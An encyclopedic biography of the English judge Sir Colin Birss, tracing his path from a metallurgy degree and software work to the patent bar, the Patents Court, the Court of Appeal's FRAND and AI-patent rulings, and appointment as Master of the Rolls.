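# Sir Colin Birss: career from patent barrister to Master of the Rolls

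## From materials science to the patent bar, 1983 to 2010

Sir Colin Birss is an English judge who became Master of the Rolls on 1 November 2026. The Master of the Rolls heads the Court of Appeal's Civil Division and is the second most senior judge in England and Wales, after the Lady Chief Justice. Birss built his reputation in patent law, and Klos (2018), in *The beekeeper*, counted him among the most influential patent judges in the world. He has been the judiciary's lead judge for artificial intelligence since 2023.

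### Barristers, courts and patents

The legal profession in England and Wales has two main branches. Solicitors advise clients and prepare cases, while barristers argue them in court and give specialist opinions. Most barristers are self-employed and share offices and clerks in groups called chambers. They qualify through one of the four Inns of Court, old London societies that still help educate them (Reed, 2025). A student becomes a barrister when an Inn "calls" them to the Bar. After many years, a successful barrister may become a King's Counsel (Queen's Counsel until 2022). Lawyers call this "taking silk", after the silk gown they wear, and silks generally lead the heavier cases with a junior barrister.

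England appoints its judges from among practising lawyers, usually in middle age, and has no separate judicial career for young graduates. Many judges sit part-time before taking a full-time post.

The County Court hears most ordinary civil claims, and the High Court hears the larger and more specialised ones. Above them is the Court of Appeal, which normally sits as three judges and whose rulings bind the courts below and, with few exceptions, the Court of Appeal itself. The highest court is the Supreme Court, which took over that role from the House of Lords in 2009. During Birss's years as a barrister, a patent claim could start in the Patents County Court, which was meant to be cheaper, or in the Patents Court, a specialist part of the High Court's Chancery Division. A dispute about whether to grant a patent began instead at the Patent Office, before a hearing officer acting for the Comptroller-General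 of Patents, who heads the office. Appeals went to the High Court.

A patent gives its owner a time-limited exclusive right over an invention, which the state grants in return for publication of how the invention works. Under the European Patent Convention, the 1973 treaty that British law follows, the invention must be new, have some industrial use and involve an inventive step, meaning that it is not obvious to someone skilled in the field. The patent document ends with numbered "claims", which define what others may not do. When an owner sues for infringement, the defendant very often replies that the patent is invalid and asks the court to revoke it. In *Aerotel Ltd v Telco Holdings Ltd*, a Court of Appeal case that Birss helped to argue, Jacob (2006) described the patent system as an incentive to research and investment that also imposes the cost of obtaining and fighting over patents,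 restricts competition and creates uncertainty for everyone else.

Most patent barristers have a science degree, though no rule requires one, because they may have to cross-examine a chemist about what other chemists would have found obvious. Even reading a claim can be technical. In *Numbers, Science and the Law*, a lecture to the Chancery Bar Association, Birss (2021) gave the example of a patent on a pain-relief patch containing 10% by weight of the active ingredient. One side took "10%" to mean 9.5% to 10.5%, and the other took it to mean 7.5% to 12.5%. The court preferred the narrower range, but thought the wider one arguable enough to give permission to appeal.

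In another of his examples, Scanchem v Nutrinova, a factory produced two years of daily figures to prove that it used a lawful manufacturing process. Readings of that kind should sometimes be the same two days in a row, but within each page of the factory's data they never were. The last figure on one page did match the first on the next about as often as chance predicts, because someone had invented the numbers a page at a time. The lawyers noticed that something was odd before a statistician did the calculations. Birss did not tell his audience whether he was one of those lawyers.

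In an interview published as *Mr Justice Birss reveals what is high on his agenda*, Birss told Managing IP that the Patents Court grades its cases from one to five for technical difficulty. Only judges with a background in science and technology can handle cases graded four or five efficiently. When the court runs short of these judges, it brings in part-time judges, usually senior silks from the patent bar.

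### Metallurgy, software and law school

Birss took a science degree, as patent barristers usually do. He read Natural Sciences (Physical) at Downing College, Cambridge, and graduated in 1986 with first-class honours in Metallurgy and Materials, according to Downing College's *Sir Colin Birss*. He then spent two years at Arthur Andersen, which was unusual experience for a patent barrister.

Birss wrote software at Andersen, which many readers will know as an accountancy firm. He has said that he worked as a programmer at "what is now Accenture", the firm that grew out of Andersen's large business building other companies' computer systems. Archives of IT's *Dr Keith Burgess OBE* (2021) traces the history of that business through an interview with one of its leading figures.

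Birss told Legal Geek, a legal technology company that was collecting profiles of lawyers who code, that he wrote his first programs in BASIC in the late 1970s, as a young teenager, while playing with logic circuits. When asked what had started his interest, he answered, "I am a geek." He built a Sinclair ZX80, a home computer sold as a kit that buyers soldered together, and later a more sophisticated machine. As a student he did some coding in the nuclear industry.

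For a year in the 1980s, Birss was what he calls the maintenance man for a FORTRAN package that financial institutions in the City of London used to set payments under finance leases. Some very valuable contracts defined the sum due as whatever figure the package produced, so a fault in the program could change what one company owed another. Birss would arrive at short notice and try to repair other people's poorly documented code for clients who wanted an answer at once and did not care how elegant it was. He has cited the experience as proof that contracts defined by software are nothing new.

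He left for the law in about 1988, but does not explain why in his own accounts. In the 2021 lecture he says only that he came to the law after a science degree and two years in computers. In the Legal Geek interview he mentions being a programmer and then a lawyer, again without giving a reason. Patent work is an obvious choice for a metallurgist who wants to be a barrister, but it is unclear whether he had it in mind from the start.

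Birss took the conversion course at City University, which teaches the core of a law degree to graduates in other subjects, and went on to the Inns of Court School of Law, where intending barristers trained at the time. He recalled that he and an engineer friend had thought of skipping a lecture on interest on damages to go to the pub, but went to the lecture. The barrister giving it dropped digits too early when working out a daily rate of interest, an error that grows with the number of days. His total did not match the model answer, and he could not see why. Birss said he began to realise then that he was in a different world.

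Birss told the same audience in 2021 that he had encountered barristers' poor mental arithmetic throughout his career. The arithmetic bothered him less than the lack of any feel for size. For example, a lawyer with a calculator might announce costs of £96,324 with great authority when a rough mental estimate would give about £30,000.

### Counsel for the Comptroller

Middle Temple, one of the four Inns of Court, called Birss to the Bar on 16 October 1990. He practised from 3 New Square, a set of chambers specialising in intellectual property: patents, copyright, trade marks and designs. His official biographies cover the next thirteen years in a phrase, and he has talked more about method than about cases. Andersen had trained him in structured code, good documentation, change control and proper testing, and he told Legal Geek that all four carry over to litigation. Legal teams often forget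 why they took a decision a year earlier because nobody wrote the reason down, and a party whose case keeps changing makes a poor impression on the court. He also kept programming for fun. While at the Bar he wrote the bare bones of a virus that could copy itself between computers through Microsoft Word, to see whether it was possible. He never released it, but he said it had been soberingly easy to make and that his commercial anti-virus software did not detect it.

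From 2003 to 2008 Birss was standing counsel to the Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks (the full title given in Middle Temple's *Masters of the Bench*). Standing counsel is the barrister a public body regularly uses in court. When an applicant appeals to a judge against a refusal by the Patent Office, the Comptroller sends counsel to explain the refusal but has no commercial stake in the result. In Aerotel, Jacob described the Comptroller's position as "trying to get it right, not to win for the sake of winning", and said that Birss had argued objectively and without taking sides.

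Aerotel was the most important of these cases, and the list of counsel confirms his part in it. The Court of Appeal heard two appeals together in August 2006. Both concerned things that do not count as inventions under the European Patent Convention, including computer programs and business methods "as such". Aerotel owned a patent on a system for prepaid telephone calls. The caller paid in advance, received a code, and rang a special exchange that checked the remaining credit, connected the call and cut it off when the money ran out. A High Court judge had revoked the patent as a mere business method. In the other appeal, Neal Macrossan, an Australian who argued his own case in writing, wanted a patent on a computer system that asked a user questions and used the answers to produce the documents needed to form a company. The Patent Office and the High Court had both refused him.

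Birss was there to answer Macrossan. Just before the hearing, Aerotel settled with Telco, the company it had been suing, and Telco's barrister left after confirming that his clients had no further interest. The appeal still went ahead, since the Court of Appeal does not normally restore a revoked patent merely because the parties agree, and Aerotel still wanted its patent for use against another company. Birss, until then neutral on the point, therefore defended the lower court's decision as an amicus curiae, an advocate who assists the court without representing either party.

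A few years earlier, the Patent Office had held one or two hearings a year on business methods and computer programs. By 2006 it was holding about four a week, and a number of those cases were waiting for this judgment. Applicants kept relying on broad remarks in old decisions that did not work when the office applied them to different facts. Birss therefore offered the court a four-step test that an examiner could follow in every case. He also criticised some decisions in which the European Patent Office had let a claim past the exclusion because it mentioned hardware, then defeated it by treating the excluded idea as already known. Birss called this "The Lord Giveth, the Lord Taketh away." Macrossan pointed out that under one version of the European approach, the claim was not always defeated at the second stage.

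Simon Thorley QC, for Aerotel, objected that the Comptroller was rewriting the statute, since the four steps were unnecessary if they meant the same as the Act and wrong if they didn't. The judges adopted the steps as a helpful restatement of existing law and applied them to both appeals. Macrossan lost. Aerotel won because the court found a new combination of equipment behind the business idea, so the court used Birss's test to reverse the decision he had stepped in to defend. Under the old law, the office was to refuse an application only if no reasonable view of the law could support it. The court agreed with Birss that a pure question of law should now be decided at the application stage, with the benefit of the doubt kept for disputed facts.

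FFII (2006), a group opposed to software patents, called the two appeals a historic opportunity and hoped both inventors would lose. In 2008, according to 8 New Square's *Symbian Appeal*, the Court of Appeal held that the four steps should govern patents on computer programs. Birss argued for the steps on his client's behalf, and the judgment treats the test throughout as the Comptroller's, so they should not be read as his personal opinion about software.

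His other appearances for the Comptroller were less conspicuous. In February 2007 he opposed an Australian company's appeal over a patent application, which Lewison decided in *Abaco Machines (Australasia) Pty Ltd, Re Patent Application* (2007). The same year he appeared in *Luxim v Ceravision*, a dispute between two companies over who was entitled to foreign patents. According to the judgment on the National Archives site, the Comptroller would normally have stayed out of such an appeal, but this one raised questions of principle about the Comptroller's own discretion in such disputes.

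### Silk, tribunal and textbook

Birss took silk in 2008, the year his work as standing counsel ended, and could now lead for private clients in the largest cases. In June 2009 he appeared for Tate & Lyle against the French company Roquette Frères in *Tate & Lyle Technology Ltd v Freres*, a three-day hearing before Lewison (2009). His junior was Thomas Mitcheson, who had opposed him in *Abaco*.

At about the same time, he took up his first judicial post, as deputy chair of the Copyright Tribunal. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Lord Justice Birss* dates the appointment to 2008, while its later announcements give 2009. Collecting societies license music, broadcasts and other works in bulk, and a business that thinks their terms unreasonable can ask the tribunal to set fairer ones. The Tate & Lyle case suggests that the post did not require him to give up his practice. He also sat on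 the professional conduct committee of the Bar's regulator, supported the Bar's scheme for free representation and taught ethics to Middle Temple students.

He is also General Editor of *Terrell on the Law of Patents*, a practitioners' textbook that dates from 1884 and that barristers and judges regularly cite in court. His biographies do not give the year he took over as editor. A general editor is responsible for the book's whole account of the law, including the large parts that never come up in his own cases.

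In October 2010 Birss became chairman of the Copyright Tribunal and, according to AIPLA's *Birss, Sir Colin*, left the Bar to become the new judge of the Patents County Court. Aerotel had sued Telco in that court in 2005, "inappropriately" in Jacob's view, given the complexity of the case and the amount of money involved. The judge at the time had transferred the case to the High Court.

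## Judge of the Patents County Court and the Patents Court, 2010 to 2020

Birss joined the Patents County Court in October 2010, the month its new rules took effect. The court had opened in 1990 with a streamlined procedure for simpler cases, and patent attorneys could argue there without a barrister. In the late 1990s, a general reform of civil procedure brought the same streamlined steps to every court, leaving little to distinguish this one. Costs were uncapped, and because the loser of an English case normally pays much of the winner's legal bill, a small firm with a good claim might not dare to bring it. Many London patent lawyers thought the court unfit for purpose, according to Sandys (2020), writing for the trade publication JUVE Patent. Birss had told the publication that after about 20 years as a barrister he was "looking for a change", and that the post let him help with the reforms.

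Birss's job was to implement a scheme that others had devised. A working group of lawyers who used the court had drafted it in 2009, and Sir Rupert Jackson, an appeal judge, endorsed it in his review of the cost of civil litigation.

### A cheaper court

Under the new rules, each side had to set out its facts and arguments in detail at the start. The judge then held a case management conference and went through the disputed issues one at a time. Neither side had an automatic right to see the other's documents, call an expert or cross-examine a witness. The judge allowed each of these only if it seemed likely to be worth the cost. Trials were to last no more than two days.

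A losing party could not normally have to pay more than £50,000 towards the winner's costs (the figure is now £60,000), with a smaller cap on each stage of the case. A £500,000 limit on damages followed in 2011. A small company could therefore estimate before it sued that, at worst, it would pay its own lawyers' fees plus £50,000. But a company that spent £120,000 on a successful case would recover less than half of that.

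Birss ran trials to a strict timetable. He told Managing IP that young barristers adapted to this at once, while some more experienced ones found it harder. He came to think that High Court trials would also be better with longer opening speeches and shorter cross-examination, because the points that matter are usually quite specific.

The number of claims rose sharply. Helmers, Lefouili and McDonagh, who evaluated the reforms for the UK Intellectual Property Office in 2015, found that they had a dramatic effect on the number and nature of cases. Birss became the court's judge when the new rules took effect, so it is impossible to tell from the figures how much of the rise was due to him. The court became the Intellectual Property Enterprise Court (IPEC) in October 2013, after he had left, and he credited his successor, Richard Hacon, with its later success. Other courts copied parts of the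 model. As examples, Birss listed the High Court's shorter trials scheme, a pilot of capped costs and elements of a new approach to disclosing documents.

### File-sharers, a red bus and the iPad

One of his first large cases, *Media CAT v Adams*, concerned a business that relied on letters seeking payment for alleged copyright infringement. Media CAT claimed to act for the owners of copyright in pornographic films. Its solicitors, ACS:Law, had obtained court orders that made internet providers hand over the names and addresses of customers whose connections had apparently been used to share the films. ACS:Law then wrote to tens of thousands of people, typically asking for £495 to settle. Media CAT sued 27 of them in the Patents County Court, but tried to drop all the cases when Birss called them in for a hearing.

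A claimant can usually abandon a claim, but in February 2011 Birss refused to let Media CAT do so because the copyright owners had not joined the proceedings and might sue the same people again. He also saw that Media CAT and ACS:Law had a strong interest in avoiding scrutiny, since the letters brought in money whether or not a court tested the claims. ACS:Law kept 65% of the proceeds. The claims had obvious gaps. An IP address can identify an internet connection but not the person using it, and it was unclear whether someone with unsecured wi-fi was liable for what a neighbour did.

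Both firms had stopped trading by the time he gave judgment. In a later ruling on costs, Birss called ACS:Law's conduct "chaotic and lamentable". In 2012, the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal suspended Andrew Crossley, who ran ACS:Law, for two years.

*Temple Island v New English Teas* (2012) was a smaller dispute that drew more criticism from lawyers. Temple Island sold London souvenirs showing a photograph of a red bus on Westminster Bridge, with the Houses of Parliament in black and white behind it under a blank white sky. New English Teas wanted something similar for its tea tins. Its director, Nicholas Houghton, took his own photographs of the scene and combined them on a computer with a stock picture of a bus. He did not reproduce any part of Temple Island's image.

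Birss nevertheless found that Houghton had infringed copyright. In his view, the photographer's creative work lay in the composition and the editing that made the red bus stand out, and Houghton had taken a substantial part of it. The defence produced other pictures that combined a red bus with a grey London. Birss thought they were irrelevant, because nobody suggested that Temple Island had copied them, and Houghton had set out to make an image like Temple Island's. But he rejected the company's description of what it owned because he found it too broad.

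Copyright is supposed to protect the way someone expresses an idea and leave the idea free for others to use. Jane Lambert, an intellectual property barrister, was uneasy that the ruling moved towards protecting the idea, and the magazine *Amateur Photographer* reported the ruling as a threat to photographers. The worry is reasonable, since a coloured bus in a grey city can be described in a sentence. Birss said he had not found the question easy, and his judgment, as a County Court decision, does not bind other courts.

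In July 2012, sitting as a deputy High Court judge, he decided whether three of Samsung's Galaxy tablets infringed Apple's registered EU design, which closely resembled the iPad. Samsung had brought the case for a declaration that they did not. A registered design protects the look of a product. Another product infringes it, even without copying, if it makes the same overall impression on an informed user, meaning someone who knows the existing designs and pays attention to them.

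From the front, the tablets looked very alike. But earlier tablets also had a flat screen in a plain rectangle with rounded corners, so Birss reasoned that an informed user would give that similarity less weight and notice the sides and back more. Samsung's tablets were thinner and had fussier backs. He wrote that they lacked the extreme simplicity of Apple's design and were "not as cool", and this difference was one reason Apple lost the case.

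Birss then ordered Apple to publicise its defeat on its website and in the press. Apple appealed against both decisions. In October 2012 the Court of Appeal upheld them in a judgment by Sir Robin Jacob, who had also written the Aerotel judgment. A German court had meanwhile granted Apple an order against one of the tablets, and Jacob thought customers needed a clear statement of the position. He let Apple put a link on its home page instead of the full notice. Apple added its own commentary to the notice, and in November the court made it publish a correction.

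### In the High Court

Birss became a High Court judge in the Chancery Division on 13 May 2013 and received the customary knighthood. He tried ordinary business and property disputes as well as patent cases, and told Managing IP that intellectual property lawyers could learn from how other people fought their cases.

From 2017 to 2019 he also supervised the Business and Property Courts in the Midlands, Wales and the west of England. These courts handle the High Court's specialist commercial work in London and several regional cities, so a company in Birmingham or Cardiff can have a substantial case heard nearby. The travelling left him less time for patent cases. London nominally had three full-time judges for the most technical patent cases, Birss, Richard Arnold and Henry Carr, but Birss said there had not really been three for some time because of his regional commitments and Carr's illness.

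Carr died in July 2019. Arnold moved to the Court of Appeal that autumn, and Birss replaced him as Judge in Charge of the Patents Court. For a while Birss was the only full-time judge equipped to hear its cases. He also expected to take over Arnold's supervision of IPEC, which was about to offer small claims hearings in seven cities outside London. He was already devoting much of his attention to work on an online system for money claims.

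### Unwired Planet v Huawei

His best-known judgment, in April 2017, concerned standard essential patents. A phone has to work with other companies' phones and networks, so the industry agrees on technical standards such as 4G. Thousands of patents cover the technology in these standards. A patent is standard essential if nobody can follow the standard without using the invention. Birss later used telecoms standards as a model for court data.

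Engineers might have chosen a different method before the industry adopted the standard, but afterwards a manufacturer cannot avoid such a patent. The owner could then threaten to stop the manufacturer's sales and demand far more than the invention is worth, a tactic known as hold-up. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) therefore asks owners to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. But manufacturers can exploit the promise by selling phones for years without paying, arguing about what is fair and making the owner sue in one country after another, which lawyers call hold-out. ETSI's rules do not set a price, and before 2017 no English court had done so after a trial.

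Unwired Planet, which made no phones, had acquired a large portfolio of patents from Ericsson and in 2014 sued Huawei and others in London. After separate technical trials, the court found two of Unwired Planet's UK patents valid and essential. Huawei was willing to take a licence only for the United Kingdom, while Unwired Planet wanted a worldwide one.

Birss considered what a willing owner and a willing manufacturer would agree if both were acting reasonably. Unwired Planet held patents in many countries and Huawei sold phones in many more. He wrote that sensible businesses would regard a separate licence for each country as "madness" because negotiating and managing them all would be so wasteful. Companies of this kind normally signed worldwide licences. He therefore held that only a worldwide licence, not a UK one, was fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND). If Huawei refused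 the terms he set, he would bar it from infringing the two patents in the UK.

#### Setting the rate

Birss began with prices other companies had agreed. Unwired Planet's patents had come from Ericsson, so Ericsson's licences were a natural comparison, especially one granted to Samsung in 2014. From this evidence he valued Ericsson's whole 4G portfolio at 0.80% of the price of a phone.

He then had to decide how large Unwired Planet's portfolio was compared with Ericsson's. Owners declare many patents essential that turn out not to be, so counting declarations was no use. Each side proposed a way to filter them. Birss thought one method left in too many patents and the other too few, so he settled on figures in between. For 4G phones, he put Unwired Planet's portfolio at 7.69%, or one thirteenth, of the strength of Ericsson's. He multiplied this by the rate for Ericsson's portfolio to get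 the benchmark rate, and did the same for older phones.

| | 4G phones | 2G and 3G phones |
|---|---|---|
| Value of Ericsson's portfolio, as a share of the phone's price | 0.80% | 0.67% |
| Unwired Planet's portfolio relative to Ericsson's | 7.69% | 4.76% |
| Benchmark rate for Unwired Planet | 0.062% | 0.032% |

On a 4G phone costing $200, Ericsson's patents would be worth $1.60 and Unwired Planet's about 12 cents. In 2014, Unwired Planet had asked for 0.2%, or 40 cents.

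Birss checked his figure by working out the total royalty it implied for all the patents he considered relevant to a 4G phone. Unwired Planet owned about 0.7% of them. If that share earned 0.062% of the phone's price, all the relevant patents together would earn about 8.8%. He found that total believable and kept his figure. The check is limited because it relies on the same kind of patent count and treats the patents as roughly equal in value.

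Finally, he adjusted for geography. He set the worldwide licence's 4G rate at 0.052% in major markets, where Unwired Planet had enough patents to justify it, and 0.026% in China, where it had fewer and where royalties were generally lower. The Chinese rate also applied in countries where Unwired Planet had little or no patent protection, since Huawei made its phones in China and so used the Chinese patents wherever it sold them. The royalty on the $200 phone would be about 10 cents in a major market and 5 cents elsewhere. King (2026) describes Birss as the first judge to calculate and set a global FRAND rate.

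#### Can one country set the price for the world?

Huawei objected that patents are national. An English judge cannot decide whether a Chinese patent is valid, yet under the licence Huawei would have to pay for Chinese patents that no court had examined. The UK accounted for only about 1% of its relevant sales, and most of those sales were in China. On this view, Birss had used two British patents to settle a dispute that belonged mainly to other courts.

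The Court of Appeal rejected the argument in October 2018. It held that Birss had decided what Unwired Planet's promise to ETSI required and had not ruled on any foreign patent, and that Huawei could still decline the licence and stop infringing in the UK. The court disagreed with him on one point, which did not affect the result. Birss had said only one set of terms could be FRAND in given circumstances, but the appeal judges thought there might be several, in which case the patent owner could choose which to offer.

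In August 2020 the Supreme Court unanimously agreed that English courts could set worldwide terms, even though they can rule only on the infringement of UK patents (MacRumors, *Apple's $502M Optis Patent Case Heads to UK Supreme Court*, 2026). The justices relied on ETSI's rules, which they read as intending that courts enforce the promise and look to commercial practice. A company that buys a licence to a large portfolio knows that some of the patents are probably invalid and pays for access without testing each one. Huawei could seek terms that would reduce the royalty if a foreign court struck down particular patents it was worried about.

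This is a good legal answer, but it does not resolve the practical complaint. Few phone makers would leave the British market to avoid a licence, so a court with jurisdiction over 1% of the sales can in effect set the price for the other 99%. Courts elsewhere can claim the same power, so the patent owner and the manufacturer each have a reason to sue first in the country that suits them.

### Optis v Apple

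The judiciary announced Birss's promotion to the Court of Appeal in July 2020, and he took up the post the following February. There he returned to FRAND rates in a much larger case. Optis had sued Apple in London in 2019 over seven patents it said were essential to 4G. The court found all seven valid and six of them essential and infringed, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Optis Cellular Technology LLC and others (Respondents) v Apple Retail UK Limited*. RPX, a patent services company, records that in 2021 the High Court held Optis entitled to an injunction unless Apple promised to take whatever licence the English courts found to be FRAND. Apple gave the promise the next month.

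In 2023, Mr Justice Marcus Smith rejected both sides' accountancy evidence and used his own method to set the price at a lump sum of $56.43 million plus interest. Optis appealed, and in May 2025 Birss, Newey and Arnold raised the sum to $502 million, with Birss writing the part of the judgment about money. The Court of Appeal's *Optis Cellular Technology LLC & Ors v Apple Retail UK Ltd & Ors* (2025) lists Newey first, although some reports describe Birss as the presiding judge.

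He had to either send the case back for another trial or work out the rate himself. As AIPPI's *Optis v Apple* explains, he thought a retrial unnecessary because the parties had conceded enough to narrow the dispute, and neither now objected to the core of the approach he meant to use. He picked the licences he considered most comparable: Optis's licence with Google, and Apple's licences with Ericsson, InterDigital, Nokia and Sisvel, the four that implied the highest rates per device.

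Many such licences are for a lump sum, so the court has to "unpack" them into a price per device. Oxera's *Reasserting the UK's FRAND framework* points out that this involves assumptions about past and future sales that the parties often dispute. Birss settled on 15 cents a device. Applied to Apple's sales from 2013 to 2027, this produced the $502 million, equivalent to roughly 3.3 billion devices. Unlike the rates in Unwired Planet, the 15-cent rate did not vary with the price of the phone.

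On 2 December 2026, a month after Birss became Master of the Rolls, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. Business Quarter's *Apple overturns $502m patent licence ruling* (2026) reports that it accepted that the Court of Appeal was entitled to reject the first valuation and calculate a rate itself. However, it held that the Court of Appeal had relied too heavily on the Google licence. Claims Journal's *Apple Wins UK Court Ruling Overturning $502M Patent License Award to Optis* (2026) describes two further errors. The Court of Appeal had said that an owner was entitled to the top of the range if several rates were FRAND. It had also disregarded the limitation period, usually six years, after which a claimant can no longer sue. Apple gained little on the limitation point because the justices left the period of past sales in its case unchanged.

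*UK Supreme Court Sets Aside Award in Optis v. Apple* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the trial judge's figure does not stand either. The appeal concerned how courts should set a worldwide rate, and they keep the power to set one, which Birss first used in 2017. The High Court must now decide again what Apple owes, nearly eight years after Optis sued, an outcome Lord Leggatt called "unappealing".

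## Patent cases about artificial intelligence in the Court of Appeal, 2021 to 2026

Sandys reported that Birss would join the Court of Appeal in October 2020. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's biography dates his appointment to 25 January 2021, while some accounts give February.

Over the next four years he heard two Court of Appeal cases about how the Patents Act 1977 applies to AI. In *Thaler v Comptroller* (2021), the applicant had named a machine as the inventor. The outcome of *Emotional Perception* (2024) depended on whether a neural network is a computer program. The Comptroller, whom Birss had once represented, was a party to both.

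### A machine named as inventor

In 2018 Stephen Thaler applied for two UK patents, one on the shape of a food container and one on a flashing light designed to attract attention. He said that DABUS, an AI system he had built and owned, had invented both on its own. Thaler and his collaborators were filing similar applications around the world, hoping to establish that the owner of such a system could patent its inventions.

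Under section 7 of the Act, anyone may apply for a patent, but the Patent Office may grant one only to three kinds of people. The first is the inventor, defined as the "actual deviser" of the invention. The second is someone who already owned the rights when the invention was made, under an agreement or a rule of law, as an employer often does. The third is anyone who later acquired the rights from either of them.

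Section 13(2) requires an applicant to file a statement (a) identifying the person or persons he believes to be the inventor and (b) indicating, if he is not the inventor himself, how he came to have the right to the patent. If he fails to do this in time, the application counts as withdrawn.

Thaler wrote "DABUS" in the box for the inventor's family name and claimed the right to the patents as the machine's owner. When the patent office objected, he filed a new form stating that the inventions had no human inventor. The office held that his applications would lapse, and Mr Justice Marcus Smith dismissed his appeal.

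All three appeal judges agreed that an inventor must be a person and that DABUS therefore did not qualify, but they disagreed about what followed from this. IPWatchdog's *DABUS Defeated Again* (2021) points out that the two patent specialists, Birss and Arnold, took opposite sides. Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing agreed with Arnold, which decided the appeal.

Arnold held that Thaler had met neither requirement of section 13(2). Thaler had been asked to identify a person and had deliberately identified something else, an answer Arnold called "a legal impossibility". Thaler claimed the right to the patents under an old principle of property law, that the owner of a tree also owns its fruit. Arnold replied first that an invention is information, and English law does not recognise property in information.

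Laing distinguished an applicant who does not know who the inventor was from one who insists that there was none. In her view, the second applicant's own form shows that he has no right to a patent, because every way of acquiring that right under section 7 requires a human inventor. She wrote that Parliament would have to amend the Act if it wanted patents for machine inventions.

### Birss's dissent

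Birss thought the case was mainly about how the Patent Office should process applications, and that the lawyers had wrongly argued it as a dispute about AI. He called it "an object lesson in the risks of advocacy being distracted by glamour". Neither side had taken the court through the law before 1977, so he reviewed it himself, starting with a statute of 1623 and drawing on the 1965 edition of Terrell, the textbook he now edits.

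Under the older law, patents went to the "true and first inventor", a phrase that also covered someone who had imported an invention into the country. By 1949 an applicant who was not that person had to name him and file his written assent, and even an honest mistake could cost the owner the patent. In 1970 the Banks Committee, which had reviewed the patent system, recommended dropping these formalities because the Patent Office had no means of checking them. Applicants would state who they believed the inventor was, and ownership disputes would go through a separate procedure. Birss read the 1977 Act as carrying out that plan. He also found a 1980s decision, *Nippon Piston Ring*, in which the judge said that the office did not have to be satisfied that an applicant was entitled to a patent.

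On this reading, Thaler had done what section 13(2) required. He had said there was no human inventor and honestly believed it, which meant only that the office had no name to print on the patent. He had also explained that he claimed the rights because he owned and ran the machine and, he said, a rule of law gave him its output. If that rule existed, he was entitled to the patents. The Comptroller could not decide whether it did, because only someone claiming a better right could raise the question. Birss accepted that nobody might ever do so, leaving Thaler's claim untested, but he thought Parliament had knowingly accepted that risk.

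Birss wrote in his dissent that machines are not persons and cannot be inventors under the Act, and he criticised the Comptroller's lawyers for conceding that DABUS was the "actual deviser". But he accepted that an invention might have no inventor, and that this did not prevent Thaler from receiving a patent.

Birss left open whether the owner of a machine has a right to its inventions, though he saw no insurmountable obstacle to a court deciding that the owner does. He gave the example of a burglar who broke into Thaler's office, read about one of the inventions and patented it in his own name. Thaler could sue for breach of confidence, and Birss thought it would be odd if the court could find for him on that point but could not say that he had a better claim to the patent than the burglar.

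Birss rightly pointed out that Thaler would have done better to be dishonest, since the office would have accepted the form at face value if he had falsely named himself as inventor. But Laing's reading of section 13(2) fits its wording more naturally. She noted that Birss found Thaler had identified the person he believed to be the inventor, then said in the next sentence that Thaler had identified nobody. She agreed that the office should not investigate the merits of a claim, but this form was defective on its face.

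The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed Thaler's appeal in December 2023. A year later, in *The Impact and Value of AI for IP and the Courts* (2024), Birss summarised the law without rearguing the case. He said that a machine cannot be an inventor in the UK, and that an invention no human can credibly claim to have invented is not patentable.

### The exclusion for computer programs

The second case concerned the exclusion of computer programs from patent protection, an area of law that Birss had helped to shape as a barrister. The European Patent Convention and the 1977 Act exclude a program only "as such", because so many machines run on software. For example, an engineer who designs a better braking system should not be denied a patent because a chip controls the brakes.

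British courts had separated the two kinds of case since 2006 with the four-step test from Aerotel, the last two steps of which appear in NIPC Law's *Emotional Perception AI Ltd v Comptroller in the Supreme Court* (2026):

1. Work out what the patent claim covers.
2. Identify what the invention actually contributes to existing knowledge.
3. Ask whether that contribution lies solely within the excluded matter, such as a computer program.
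4. If it does not, check that the contribution is technical.

The European Patent Office, which applies the same treaty, rejected this test the month after the Court of Appeal adopted it. Under its own "any hardware" approach, a claim avoids the exclusion if it involves any physical equipment, however ordinary. The office then decides whether the invention is new and not obvious.

Emotional Perception AI wanted a patent on a system that recommends music and other media. A listener who likes one track receives another that should produce a similar emotional response. The system uses an artificial neural network, which passes numbers through successive layers of calculation, each applying adjustable values called weights and biases. During training, the system adjusts these values to bring the network's output closer to a target. HLC's *Emotional Perception v Comptroller of Patents* explains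 that the training data included labels such as "happy" or "sad", which allowed the system to link a track's mood with its physical properties.

The Patent Office refused the application in June 2022, treating the invention as a computer program. Sir Anthony Mann disagreed in the High Court in November 2023, reasoning that a person writes a computer program, whereas a neural network acquires its weights through training. The patent blog Tufty the Cat described this reasoning as deeply flawed, and repeated the criticism in *Emotional Perception at the Court of Appeal* (2024).

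### Birss on neural networks

The Court of Appeal restored the refusal in July 2024. Birss gave the judgment, and this time Arnold agreed with him, as did the third judge, Nicola Davies (Bond, *AI Is Just a Computer Program After All*).

Birss began by defining a computer as "a machine which processes information" and a program as a set of instructions for a computer to do something (Mathys & Squire, *Emotional Perception High Court ruling overturned by Court of Appeal*, 2024). According to A&O Shearman, he noted that neither side had offered a better definition of a computer, and he took his idea of a program from earlier cases, including Aerotel.

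The company argued that a neural network's weights were not a program. Under Birss's definitions they were a program, because they determine how the machine processes the information it receives. It made no difference that training had produced the weights, or whether the network ran as software on an ordinary computer or as a purpose-built circuit. A neural network could still be patented, but the applicant had to show a technical contribution, as with any other software.

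Emotional Perception had not shown a technical result. Its system might choose better songs, but a song's fit with the listener's mood is not technical. Norton Rose Fulbright concludes that neither the training that creates an AI system nor a non-technical output can help an applicant past the exclusion. Six days after the judgment, the Patent Office published new guidance for its examiners.

### What survived in the Supreme Court

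In February 2026 the UK Supreme Court unanimously allowed the company's appeal in *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents*. The court's summary sets out three rulings, of which only one upheld Birss's reasoning.

The justices abandoned the Aerotel test after almost 20 years. An Enlarged Board of the European Patent Office had firmly endorsed the "any hardware" approach in 2021, and British courts should follow such a decision unless they are convinced it is wrong. The justices also thought that Aerotel, by starting with the contribution to existing knowledge, mixed the question of whether something is an invention with the separate question of whether it is new.

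The justices agreed with Birss that a neural network is a computer program. They said that a definition limited to conventional digital machines would tie the law to one kind of technology and leave out analogue and quantum computers. Their account of the network differed a little from his. SCL's *Neural network configurations make Emotional return to identification as programs* (2024) reports that the Court of Appeal had treated the network itself as a computer. The justices treated the network as the set of instructions and the computer as whatever machine carried them out.

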